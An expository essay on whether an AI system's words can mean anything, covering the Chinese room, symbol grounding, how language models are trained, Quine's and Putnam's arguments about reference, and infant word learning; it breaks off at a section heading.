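# Whether Meaning Can Be Grounded in AI Systems

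## What would it take for an AI system's words to mean something?

In philosophy and AI research, grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the world without relying on an outside interpreter. A road sign with a picture of a tree has no grounding of its own, because it is about trees only if drivers interpret it that way. When a person says "tree", her word seems to be about trees even if nobody is listening. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether a computer is more like the sign or the speaker. The argument now centres on language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. They can write a competent page on pruning an apple tree, although they learned mostly from other people's writing.

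### Three questions about "tree"

One way to explain what "tree" means is to say what it applies to. The word's extension is the set of all trees, which includes oaks and pines but not lamp posts. Reference is the relation between the word and those things. Philosophers of language often treat "is a tree" as a function that returns "true" for any object in the set and "false" for any other object, which is enough for a simple sentence such as "That is a tree."

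Extension leaves something out, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. The two descriptions then have the same extension, yet a person can be certain that every animal with a heart has a heart and have no opinion about whether it has kidneys. So one may also want to know a speaker's concept of a tree, the mental state she uses to sort things into trees and other things and to draw inferences about them. A forester and a four-year-old may have very different concepts and still be talking about the same plants.

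Neither answer explains why the word means what it does. English speakers could have used the sound "tree" for rivers, and metasemantics is the study of which facts about them make it a word for trees. A semantic theory assigns meanings to words and sentences, while a metasemantic theory explains why those assignments are the right ones for a given group of speakers. The encyclopedia compares the two to an anthropologist's tasks of recording a community's table manners and finding out how a set of manners comes to govern a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) uses the example of "bachelor". A semantic theory states that the word means an adult unmarried male, and a metasemantic theory could explain this by how speakers coordinate with each other, by the word's history, or by what speakers believe.

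A chatbot can produce a good definition of "tree", but a printed dictionary contains one too, and nobody concludes that the dictionary is talking about trees. The dispute is over the metasemantic question of what, if anything, makes the chatbot's own "tree" a word for trees. If the only answer is that its readers know about trees, then the chatbot's words, like the road sign's, depend on their readers for their meaning.

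### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers are like the sign is in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the American philosopher John Searle (1980). Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a set of programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Such a program could correctly answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail.

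Searle, who reads no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify the symbols only by their shape. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, the symbols he returns answers, and the rules a program. He eventually follows the rules so well that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories in English and ask him questions about them. Judged from outside, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

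The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a version of Searle's argument with two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false. Searle also drew a wider lesson, that a program is only syntax (rules for handling symbols by their form) and that syntax is not enough for meaning. By following such rules, he could answer any number of questions about trees while knowing only that one squiggle comes after another.

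The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system of man, rules, scratch paper and stored symbols understands Chinese, and the man is just one component, much like the processor in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block made a good objection to this. They argued that memorising the rules would not make Searle identical with the system, and that the result would be more like two people in one head. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" The answer does not give Searle's height, and his beliefs and memories play no part in producing it. So his failure to understand is poor evidence that nothing there understands. But this does not show that something does, and Searle had a point when he complained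 that the systems reply assumes what it ought to prove.

Other critics agree that the room understands nothing, but blame its isolation from the world. They argue that if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols could acquire meaning from the things the robot sees and handles. Searle answered that the camera would only send in more symbols for the man to shuffle. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that even if a little man in the robot's head is the wrong sort of causal link to the world, it doesn't follow that every causal link is wrong. Fodor admitted, though, that nobody knew what the right ones were.

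### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. You look up the character for "tree" and find a string of other characters, then look those up and find more. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless, because people have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way. Harnad attributed their success to their first language and their experience of the world. He then asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a *first* language from the same dictionary. He thought that was impossible, and added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could have meanings that belong to the system when it has only other symbols to explain them.

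Harnad's proposed solution begins with the senses. When a learner sees a tree (his own example was a horse), it casts a shape on her retina, and she forms an analog copy of that shape, which Harnad called an iconic representation. By superimposing such copies, she can tell two trees apart and judge how alike they are. She cannot yet identify either of them as a tree, because there are too many copies and they blend into one another. To do that, she needs a categorical representation, a copy filtered down to the features that reliably distinguish trees from things she might confuse with them. Evolution may have supplied a few of these filters, but the rest must be learned from experience. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them by adjusting its connections in response to feedback about the correct names. "Tree" then becomes the name for whatever passes the filter.

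Once some names are grounded this way, others can be grounded through description. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could pick out a zebra on first seeing one. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", as "sapling" could from "young" and "tree". Harnad believed that the rest of a natural language could be built up by such combinations, but the zebra example is weak support for so broad a claim. The scheme is harder to apply to a word like "mortgage" than to "tree".

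*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes Harnad's problem from Searle's by their targets. Searle's argument is against both symbolic AI and neural networks, while Harnad's was only against symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate explicit symbols by explicit rules. Harnad even counted it as a strength of neural networks that they escape the problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems. However, the networks in his proposal learned from sensory input. A language model is a neural network that learns mostly from text, so its situation is much like that of the learner in the footnote who has all of Chinese literature and nothing else. It is not clear where language models fit in Harnad's 1990 categories.

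### What a language model does with "tree"

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list that developers fix before training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) mentions a list of 128,000. A short, common word such as "tree" is usually a single token, while rarer words are split in odd places. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024). Each token has a number. The number for "tree" has no connection to trees, just as the shapes of the Chinese characters in Searle's Chinese room thought experiment had no connection, for him, to what they meant.

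The number selects a vector, a long list of numerical values that, unlike the number, is not arbitrary. Training adjusts these values, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. In older systems every word had a single vector, so the bank of a river and the bank that lends money had the same one. Most current language models use a design called the Transformer, in which many successive layers revise each token's vector based on the tokens around it. The "tree" in "family tree" and the "tree" in "the cat is up a tree" start with the same vector and end with different ones.

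*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes how the language model uses the last vector in the sequence to compute a probability for every token on the list. After "The leaves fell from the", "tree" might get 0.4 and "parliament" close to 0. The system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again.

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the computer does this on vast quantities of existing text, where the next token is there to check against. If the next token is "tree", the penalty is

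$$-\log P(\text{tree} \mid \text{all the preceding tokens}).$$

If the next word in the training text is "tree", a language model that gave it a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. Training slightly adjusts billions of the model's internal values to reduce the total penalty, and trees affect this process only through what people have written about them.

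Developers then train the language model further on examples of instructions with good responses. They also have people rank its outputs and, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes, train a second network on the rankings to predict which outputs people will prefer. The second network's scores guide the next round of adjustments to the language model. If the language model has written that pines drop all their needles every autumn, a rater who knows pines can mark it down. People's acquaintance with trees therefore influences the model a second time, though still through their opinions about text.

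Many systems take in more than text. Some also convert images into vectors, so they can associate "tree" with pictures of trees as well as with other words. Many also run inside a harness, which is software around the language model that applies it to particular tasks and may let it search the web, run a program or take a reading from an instrument. A system with a camera is closer to the robot that Searle's critics had in mind, but his answer to them, that pixel values are only more numbers, can be given here too. Whether people accept that answer will depend on whether they think causal contact with trees helps give "tree" its meaning.

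### Why "it is only statistics" does not settle the matter

Many people who learn how this works conclude that the words cannot mean anything to the machine. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) makes the sceptical case well. Someone who types "Mao Zedong was..." into a chatbot is not asking for an opinion, on this account, but requesting the likeliest continuation. Such systems use language without being language users, because they have no communicative intentions and their words have no intrinsic meaning. (Talk of the likeliest continuation fits a language model straight after pre-training better than one that human ratings have since reshaped, but the objection does not hang on that.)

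The step from the description to the conclusion is weak. "It predicts the next token" describes what training rewarded and what the model outputs, but not how the model produces that output. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now generally called Blockhead, that converses by looking up replies that a large team wrote in advance. Most philosophers deny that Blockhead is intelligent, even if its answers are flawless, because of how it produces them. Millière and Buckner propose treating "language models are Blockheads" as a hypothesis to test. The evidence they review is mixed. Language models can recite long stretches of their training text, but they can also blend patterns from it into new text. Both processes are statistical, so calling a model statistical doesn't distinguish between them.

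Brains are a parallel case. The inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out that they work by changing concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are meaningless in themselves, yet few people infer that brains understand nothing. Millière and Buckner call the general mistake the "Redescription Fallacy", which is ruling out a capacity merely because the system's workings can be described in more basic terms.

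An odd failure doesn't necessarily show that a language model lacks understanding. For example, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to tokens, the chunks of text that models process. If the word arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the model has no direct access to its letters, so the failure is closer to a problem with perception than with understanding.

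None of this shows that a language model's "tree" refers to trees. The sceptic may well be right, but she needs to defend a premise about what gives words their meaning, such as that it comes only from speakers' intentions or only from sensory contact with the world. Her opponent needs a premise of the same kind.

### Three things called a model

The word "model" makes these arguments needlessly hard to follow because it is used in two senses. A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. A world model is a simplified description of the world that a person, program or AI system works by, such as a forester's rough sense of how quickly a spruce grows. Whether a language model contains a world model is a question for experiment, not terminology. People also confuse programs with world models outside AI. Staff at the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, tell scientists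 that "the code is not the model". The institute's *Responsible mathematics and metaphors of semantics* (2023) defends this habit as a proposal for using the word better.

Logicians also use "model" in a different sense, for a set of objects with an assignment of extensions to symbols. "Structure" is a less confusing name for this. Take the set containing one oak, one pine and one lamp post, and let the symbol *T* have the oak and the pine as its extension. In this structure, "Something is not *T*" is true because the lamp post is not in the extension of *T*. Formal semantics, the mathematical study of such assignments, can develop a lot from simple structures like this one. But the logician stipulated that *T* applies to the oak, whereas nobody stipulated that "tree" does. Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word like "tree" apply to things without such a stipulation.

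### Conscious understanding

Much of the force of Searle's story comes from readers imagining themselves as the man in the room, and by 2010 Searle was stating his conclusion in terms of consciousness as well as meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support the added conclusion about consciousness. One could hold that a program understands Chinese but experiences nothing, or that an elaborate robot has the experiences of a dog but no language. Harnad also admitted that even if a system passed all his tests, that would not guarantee he had captured subjective meaning.

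Grzankowski and colleagues recommend treating these matters separately. They argue that beliefs and desires can be explained in ways that demand little of the thing that has them, so ordinary behaviour can be decent, though defeasible, evidence for them, while conscious experience calls for much more caution. They do not discuss reference under that heading, but it is reasonable to treat it the same way. One can then investigate whether and how "tree" in a machine's output is connected to trees, while leaving open whether the machine feels anything. Searle would not have accepted the separation, because he still regarded meaning as subjective and bound up with consciousness when many of his colleagues were coming to think that it depends on connections with the world outside the head.

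## Why do examples alone not fix what "tree" means?

People often learn a word like "tree" by being shown some trees, and perhaps a lamp post or two for contrast. But however many trees a learner has seen, she still has to decide whether to call the next thing she meets a tree. Some philosophers have also argued that even knowing whether "tree" applies in every scene she could ever see would not settle what the word refers to.

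### Counting the candidates

Suppose a learner can notice only whether an object is woody, whether it is taller than a person, and whether it has leaves. Each answer is yes or no, so she can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. Let a concept be any way of sorting those eight kinds into trees and non-trees. With two choices for each kind, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible concepts.

Suppose a learner sorts things only by whether they are woody, tall and leafy. That gives eight kinds of thing and 256 possible concepts of "tree", each including a different set of kinds. A teacher shows her an oak in June, which has all three features, and says it is a tree. He then shows her a lamp post (tall only) and a dandelion (leafy only) and says they are not. Each label settles one kind and halves the number of concepts that fit, so 32 remain. In January she sees an oak that has dropped its leaves.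 Of the 32 concepts, 16 count it as a tree and 16 do not, and the split is just as even for each of the other four unlabeled kinds. Unless she already prefers some concepts to others, the three examples give her no guidance about these five kinds.

More experience helps less than one might expect. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ kinds and $2^{2^n}$ concepts, and labels for $k$ different kinds leave

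$$2^{2^n - k}$$

concepts that fit. Twenty features give 1,048,576 kinds. After a million labels, each for a different kind, $2^{48{,}576}$ concepts would still be in the running.

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024), in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, apply this reasoning to a child whose visual input is one million bits, supposing that a word could mean any yes/no function of that input. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs and two to the power of *that* number of functions. To pick one out, the child would need a label for every possible input. The number of labels has 301,030 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Real children need only a handful of examples, and sometimes just one, to get a new word roughly right. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a child can attach words to only a tiny fraction of the things she could compute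 from what she sees.

Ten yes/no labels can single out one concept from at most 1,024 equally likely ones, so a child who learns "tree" from ten examples must start with something like a shortlist of concepts, or a ranking that has the same effect. With a ranking, she may still be able to consider "woody thing, but only in June", as long as she tries it late. The arithmetic doesn't show where the shortlist or ranking comes from. It could be inborn, or she could have built it up over months of looking at things before anyone named them.

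### Gavagai

In the three-feature world, eight labels would fix the concept. In 1960, Quine described a case where no number of labels would be enough.

Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it, he has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and see whether people agree. At first he doesn't even know their words for yes and no. (Quine suggested repeating people's own remarks back to them and noting which word they usually answer with.) Suppose this goes as well as it could, and the speakers agree to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations where the linguist would agree to "Rabbit?"

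He still can't infer that "gavagai" applies to rabbits. It might apply to undetached rabbit parts, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are some of its parts and its current stage, so all three readings predict the same answers. Pointing doesn't help either, because a finger aimed at an oak is also aimed at a patch of bark and at the oak's present stage.

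A cleverer question would not necessarily settle whether "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits or to rabbit parts. The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A "yes" seems to favour whole rabbits, because an ear and a foot are different parts of one rabbit. But to ask the question, he needs a phrase in the speaker's language that he translates as "is the same as". If he instead translates that phrase as "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker who answers "yes" could still be talking about parts. Quine thought that a translator could always make adjustments of this kind, because a language's devices for sameness, number and plurals depend on each other, and the linguist has to guess at all of them together.

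The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* calls this the inscrutability of reference. It distinguishes this from the indeterminacy of translation, Quine's broader claim that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate whole sentences in incompatible ways. The rabbit example supports only the inscrutability of reference, since everyone can agree that "Gavagai" as a complete sentence reports that a rabbit is present.

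Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, sets out an argument shared by Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson. The first premise is that people's use of language, described purely as behaviour, is compatible with indefinitely many reference relations. The second is that use, so described, is all that determines reference. If both are true, there is no fact about what a word refers to. The example of rabbit parts makes the first premise plausible. The second is much easier to doubt, because the speaker's brain, the history of the word, or the nature of rabbits might also help determine reference.

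### Shuffling an oak, a pine and a rock

Quine's alternatives all still involve the rabbit. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the referents of words could change far more drastically while every sentence kept its truth value.

Suppose a world contains only an oak, a pine and a rock, named Al, Bo and Cy. We can shuffle what every name and predicate stands for by replacing the oak with the pine, the pine with the rock and the rock with the oak.

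| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Al" | the oak | the pine |
| "Bo" | the pine | the rock |
| "Cy" | the rock | the oak |
| "is a tree" | the oak, the pine | the pine, the rock |
| "is taller than" | oak over pine, oak over rock, pine over rock | pine over rock, pine over oak, rock over oak |

On the usual interpretation, "Al is a tree" is true because "Al" refers to the oak, which is in the extension of "tree". On the shuffled interpretation, "Al" refers to the pine, which is in the new extension, so the sentence is still true. "Cy is a tree" is still false, because "Cy" now refers to the oak instead of the rock, and the oak is not in the new extension. "Al is taller than Cy" is still true, although "is taller than" now stands for an odd relation that the pine has to the oak. "Something is not a tree" is also still true, now because of the oak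 rather than the rock.

The same holds for every other sentence in this language. If $\pi$ is the shuffle and $E$ is the extension of a predicate, then for any object $x$,

$$x \in E \iff \pi(x) \in \pi(E),$$

where $\pi(E)$ is the set of things to which the shuffle sends the members of $E$. So each simple sentence keeps its truth value, and relations work the same way with pairs of objects. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so those sentences keep their values too. "Every" and "some" range over all the objects, and a shuffle only changes the order of the list. Of the six ways to shuffle three objects (counting the one that leaves everything in place), four change the extension of "tree".

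Reinterpreting words can preserve a sentence's truth value in every possible situation, not only in the world as it is. Putnam showed this in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". In situations where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, his reinterpretation makes "cat" stand for cherries and "mat" for trees. In situations where a cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual extensions. In all other situations, they stand for two sorts of thing that are never on each other. The reinterpreted sentence is then true in exactly the same possible situations as the original.

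Putnam meant the result to discredit metaphysical realism, as PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* explains. He did not believe that "cat" might really refer to cherries. Metaphysical realists hold that even an ideal theory, one that fits every observation anyone could make, might still be false. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Putnam argued that such a theory will always be true on some interpretation that meets every requirement its users could state, and asked what could make that interpretation the wrong one. He relied mainly on the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a result in logic about the sizes of the structures in which a theory can be true. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis pointed out that the argument needed less mathematics, because a simple shuffle is enough if the world contains enough things. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman had made essentially the same point in 1928.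 Like Putnam, Lewis found the conclusion incredible, but he inferred that something besides the truth of what people say must constrain what their words refer to.

### Three of Putnam's trees

Some of Putnam's other examples suggest what that something might be. In one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* presents it, there are no trees on Mars, and a Martian who looks at a blob of paint forms a mental image exactly like one that a person on Earth has of a tree. Putnam concludes that the Martian is not thinking of trees. In his own version, a spaceship drops a picture of a tree on a planet whose inhabitants have never seen one. A critic could say that a roundabout causal chain still runs from real trees, through the picture, to the inhabitants' minds, so Putnam added that the picture might have come from spilled paint.

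The example shows that resemblance is not enough for reference and suggests that some causal contact with trees is needed. This contact can be indirect. If a visitor from Earth told the Martian about trees, the Martian could presumably talk about them without ever seeing one, because she would have learned the word from someone whose community was familiar with trees.

Putnam's second example is a brain that has always lived in a vat, wired to a computer that gives it the experiences of an ordinary life. This arrangement came about by chance. The brain thinks "There is a tree outside" exactly when a person with the same experiences would. On Putnam's view, its "tree" does not refer to trees, because it has had no contact with them. A colony of such brains could correct each other's usage for centuries and their "tree" would still not refer to trees, because none of them would have a connection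 to trees to pass on.

Lewis suggested that such a brain's word "Vienna" could refer instead to the part of the computer program that causes its "Vienna" thoughts. "Tree" would work the same way, so the brain's thought "There is a tree outside" might be true. Lewis added that this rules out only certain errors and that the brain could still be wrong about a great deal.

Putnam used the example against scepticism, arguing that facts about reference show that we are not brains of this kind. Many philosophers replied that if he were right, people would no longer know what their own words meant. Ludwig (1992) argued in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* that this does not follow. The example is weaker evidence about reference than the Martian's blob of paint. Someone who feels that the brain is having mistaken thoughts about trees will not be persuaded that causal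 contact is necessary for reference.

The third example is more realistic. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, Putnam (1975) said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He had the same concept of both, that of a common deciduous tree. Yet when he used the words, "elm" still referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. He had presumably walked past plenty of both, so his own contact with trees doesn't explain the difference. Putnam's explanation was that he relied on other people who could tell the trees apart, which he called the division of linguistic labour. In the same way, someone can wear a gold ring, and care that it is gold, while leaving it to a jeweller to test the metal. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than to a hammer, which one person can use.

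Lewis's paper suggests a good objection, which is that a speaker might have a different description for each word after all, such as "the trees that are the source, in the right way, of my uses of 'beech'". But Putnam had also imagined Twin Earth, a planet where he has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate and people have swapped the words "elm" and "beech". The duplicate would have the same description in his head, but it would pick out different trees because "my uses" would mean the duplicate's uses. In Putnam's best-known version of the story, the liquid in Twin Earth's lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the liquid's chemical composition, a speaker on each planet could have had all the same beliefs about what they called "water". Putnam held that the speaker on Earth was nevertheless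 referring to H₂O and the speaker on Twin Earth to XYZ.

Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as what is in the lakes and what experts can recognise. It gives a reason to reject Quine and Davidson's second premise, because two people who behave identically can refer to different things if they live in different surroundings.

### Causes, and whether they are "just more theory"

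An externalist would naturally reply to the shuffled world that when the teacher points and says "Al is a tree", the oak is reflecting light into his eyes. The pine plays no part in causing what he says, so on this view an interpretation on which "Al" names the pine is wrong.

Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". Suppose speakers add the sentence "A name refers to whatever causes people to use it" to their beliefs. We can also extend the shuffle to "causes" and "refers". Then "causes" stands for a relation that the pine, not the oak, has to people's uses of "Al", and the added sentence is still true. To prevent this, Putnam wrote, "causes" would already have to be attached to one definite relation "with metaphysical glue".

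Lewis, following the philosopher Michael Devitt, thought that this misunderstood the causal theorist's proposal. She requires the right interpretation to connect names to the things that actually cause people to use them. An interpretation can make her *sentence* about causes true without meeting that requirement. Similarly, a driver who decides that "50" means ninety can truly say "I am doing 50" while driving at ninety, but he is still breaking a speed limit of fifty.

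Lewis also explained why Putnam's reply is so hard to beat in a debate. Whatever account of reference someone gives, a challenger can ask how the words of that account refer. The defender can repeat the account, which begs the question, or give another one and face the same challenge. She can't win the debate, but her account may still be correct. I think Lewis has the stronger argument, because Putnam's reply works only if nothing besides what speakers say and think can fix what they refer to, which externalists deny.

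Causal theories still have to explain why the teacher is talking about the oak rather than the other causes of what he says, such as the oak's bark, its present stage, and the light on his retina. Pointing at one tree also does not determine what else counts as the same sort of thing. In his 1975 paper Putnam observed that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" relies on a background category, liquid, and on a relation of being the same liquid. If the glass turns out to contain gin, the definition no longer holds. Someone who points to an oak and says "this is a tree" likewise relies on a relation of sameness that includes pines but not dandelions, and pointing does not supply that relation.

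Another problem is deciding which causal chains count. On one version of the theory, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that people express with it. Putnam noted that textbooks may be the dominant source of most people's beliefs about electrons, which would make "electron" refer to textbooks. He also acknowledged that he and the philosopher Saul Kripke had explained how a name passes from speaker to speaker once someone has singled out a thing to name, but not how any word or pointing gesture comes to refer in the first place.

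### Are some things easier to refer to?

Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the things words refer to. Most of the classes into which we could sort things are arbitrary, but a few follow real similarities and differences. Lewis called these classes elite and, adapting an idea from G. H. Merrill, proposed that they are more eligible to be what words refer to. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, and both are far more eligible than a random assortment. On this view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances the truth of what people say against the eligibility of what it assigns to their words.

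In the three-object world, both interpretations make the same sentences true, but eligibility favors the usual one. An oak and a pine have more in common than a pine and a rock, and being taller is a more natural relation than its scrambled counterpart. Lewis's proposal could also help with the counting problem, but only if learners tend to notice the same similarities that make a class natural. This is a further assumption, because eligibility is supposed to settle what "tree" refers to whether or not a child can find out.

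The idea is hard to apply to a word like "tree". Lewis gave the highest rank to fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge, and ranked other classes by how long a chain of definitions it takes to reach them. He admitted that the chains for cats and pencils would be long, and he did not write one out. Evolutionary descent doesn't easily pick out trees either, because an oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. The class of seed plants follows descent more neatly, but it includes dandelions. Lewis can answer that people's refusal to call a dandelion a tree outweighs the neatness of that class, though he conceded that the terms of this trade-off are vague.

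He made a more damaging concession in a footnote, where he wrote that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. His proposal therefore deals with wild reinterpretations much better than with Quine's modest ones.

The proposal also makes a demanding philosophical assumption. Bas van Fraassen (1997), in a paper also called *Putnam's Paradox*, observed that it requires classes both to be real and to divide into natural and arbitrary ones. Putnam called the idea "spooky". Lewis replied that physicists already claim to discover which properties are fundamental. That is a fair defence of natural classes, but it does not explain why naturalness should affect reference. Lewis thought it did mostly because something must rule out the shuffled interpretations, and naturalness would.

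### Concepts that come before the word

Another reply is that a child already has the concept of a tree before she learns the word, and the examples only tell her which of her concepts goes with "tree". In a simple version from Wentworth and Lorell, the child first sorts her experience into clusters of similar things, without any labels. If the clusters don't overlap much, she then needs only about one labelled example for each.

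This is the most direct answer to the counting problem, and it fits how quickly children learn. But it moves much of the problem to an earlier stage, because the clusters a learner finds depend on which features she compares, and something has to explain why she compares those. Wentworth and Lorell say the explanation would probably have to be repeated for the features. They hope this repetition ends in a shared sense of which things are near each other in space and time. They also say that clusters are too simple to capture the meanings of most everyday words.

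Prior concepts do much less to answer Putnam, because if "tree" gets its reference from a concept in the child's head, something must make that concept a concept of trees. Putnam raised this difficulty for the hypothesis, then popular in cognitive psychology, that the brain computes in an inner language called mentalese. If a mentalese word gets its meaning only from the brain's program for using it, and the program deals only with what is inside the brain, then one can shuffle the extensions of mentalese words just as one can shuffle those of English words. Lewis thought it would be better to begin with people's thoughts and explain language afterwards, but he agreed that this "would relocate, rather than avoid, the problem".

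Some linguists and philosophers build a theory of language on this shift from words to concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an approach, associated with Noam Chomsky, on which words have no extensions. In Paul Pietroski's version, the meaning of a word is an instruction for building a concept. This fits words like "line", which people apply to fishing lines, waiting lines and lines of thought without seeming to use three unrelated words. "Tree", as applied to oaks and family trees, may be similar. But Pietroski allows that concepts may have extensions even if words do not, and if a concept of trees has one, we still need to explain how it got it.

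Two brains in vats, wired to the same computer, could sort their experiences into the same clusters. Each could learn "tree" from a single example, and they could then use the word with each other without misunderstanding. But if Putnam is right about such brains, neither would ever have referred to a tree.

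## What must infants already know to learn a first word?

The counting argument does not settle whether children are born favouring some concepts over others or start to in their first months. To find out, psychologists test babies who cannot yet talk, often by timing how long they look at things. Babies tend to look longer at something new or unexpected, so an experimenter can repeat an event until a baby loses interest, then see which changes make the baby look longer again.

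### Objects, agents and categories

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that infants have "core knowledge", a few early systems for tracking things such as objects, agents and quantities. In an experiment she and Philip Kellman published in 1983, four-month-olds watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies lost interest, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either one long rod or two short ones with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the two short rods, which suggests that they had expected a single object. A baby who sees the world this way is unlikely to start by guessing that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit parts". But newborns did not show the same expectation in later experiments, so it may depend on a few months of visual experience or brain growth.

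Infants also form expectations about other people's goals. In *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information* (2014), 7-month-olds who had seen someone reach for one of two objects looked longer if the person later reached for the other one. Such expectations are useful for learning words because a learner has to work out which thing a speaker has in mind.

The evidence about categories now includes brain scans. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to awake babies in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They got usable data from 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds. The babies saw three pictures of each of twelve kinds of thing, including cats, shopping carts and trees. The researchers then compared the brain's responses to every pair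 of pictures.

They looked in particular at a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects. Already at two months, responses there were more alike for pictures of the same kind of thing than for pictures of different kinds, even after the researchers allowed for colour, size, elongation and compactness. The contrast between animals and other things was faint at first and sharpened with age. Its correlation with a simple animal/non-animal scheme was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. (At every age, the response to a rubber duck resembled the responses to animals.)

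These figures are averages over many babies and all twelve categories. A distinctive response to trees is not yet a concept of a tree, which a baby would have to use to sort things or draw inferences. The study also doesn't show that the categories are inborn. The babies' responses matched the internal states of artificial neural networks trained on images, with or without labels, better than those of an untrained network. So a learner could in principle pick up such categories just by looking. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that two months of blurry vision fully explain the categories, but they leave the question open.

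By three months, words affect how babies sort things. *Meaning as mentalization* (2024) describes experiments in which babies of that age saw several objects and heard the same made-up word with each. The babies formed a category and extended it to new objects, but they did not do this when they heard tones instead of words.

### The first words

In 2012, Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley reported that babies understand their first words earlier than researchers had believed. The previous estimate was about eight months. They showed pictures to babies aged six to nine months, had a parent name one of the pictures, and recorded where the baby looked. On the whole, the babies looked more at the picture their parent had named. The babies must have learned these words, which were ordinary ones for foods and body parts, at home, because nobody had taught the words in the laboratory.

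Results from other languages are less encouraging. Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021), in *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds*, tested 42 infants using an unfamiliar man's voice. Overall, the infants looked no more at the named picture than at the other one. They did better when one of the two words was much more common than the other. *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants?* (2019) found evidence of word knowledge only when the words differed in this way. A baby could use that difference without really knowing either word, by matching a familiar sound with a familiar sight.

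Six-month-olds probably connect some words with some things, then, but the connections may be loose. A baby who turns to the banana on hearing "banana" might be just as willing to apply the word to a pear, so a correct look is little evidence of which things the baby thinks the word covers.

### Four biases

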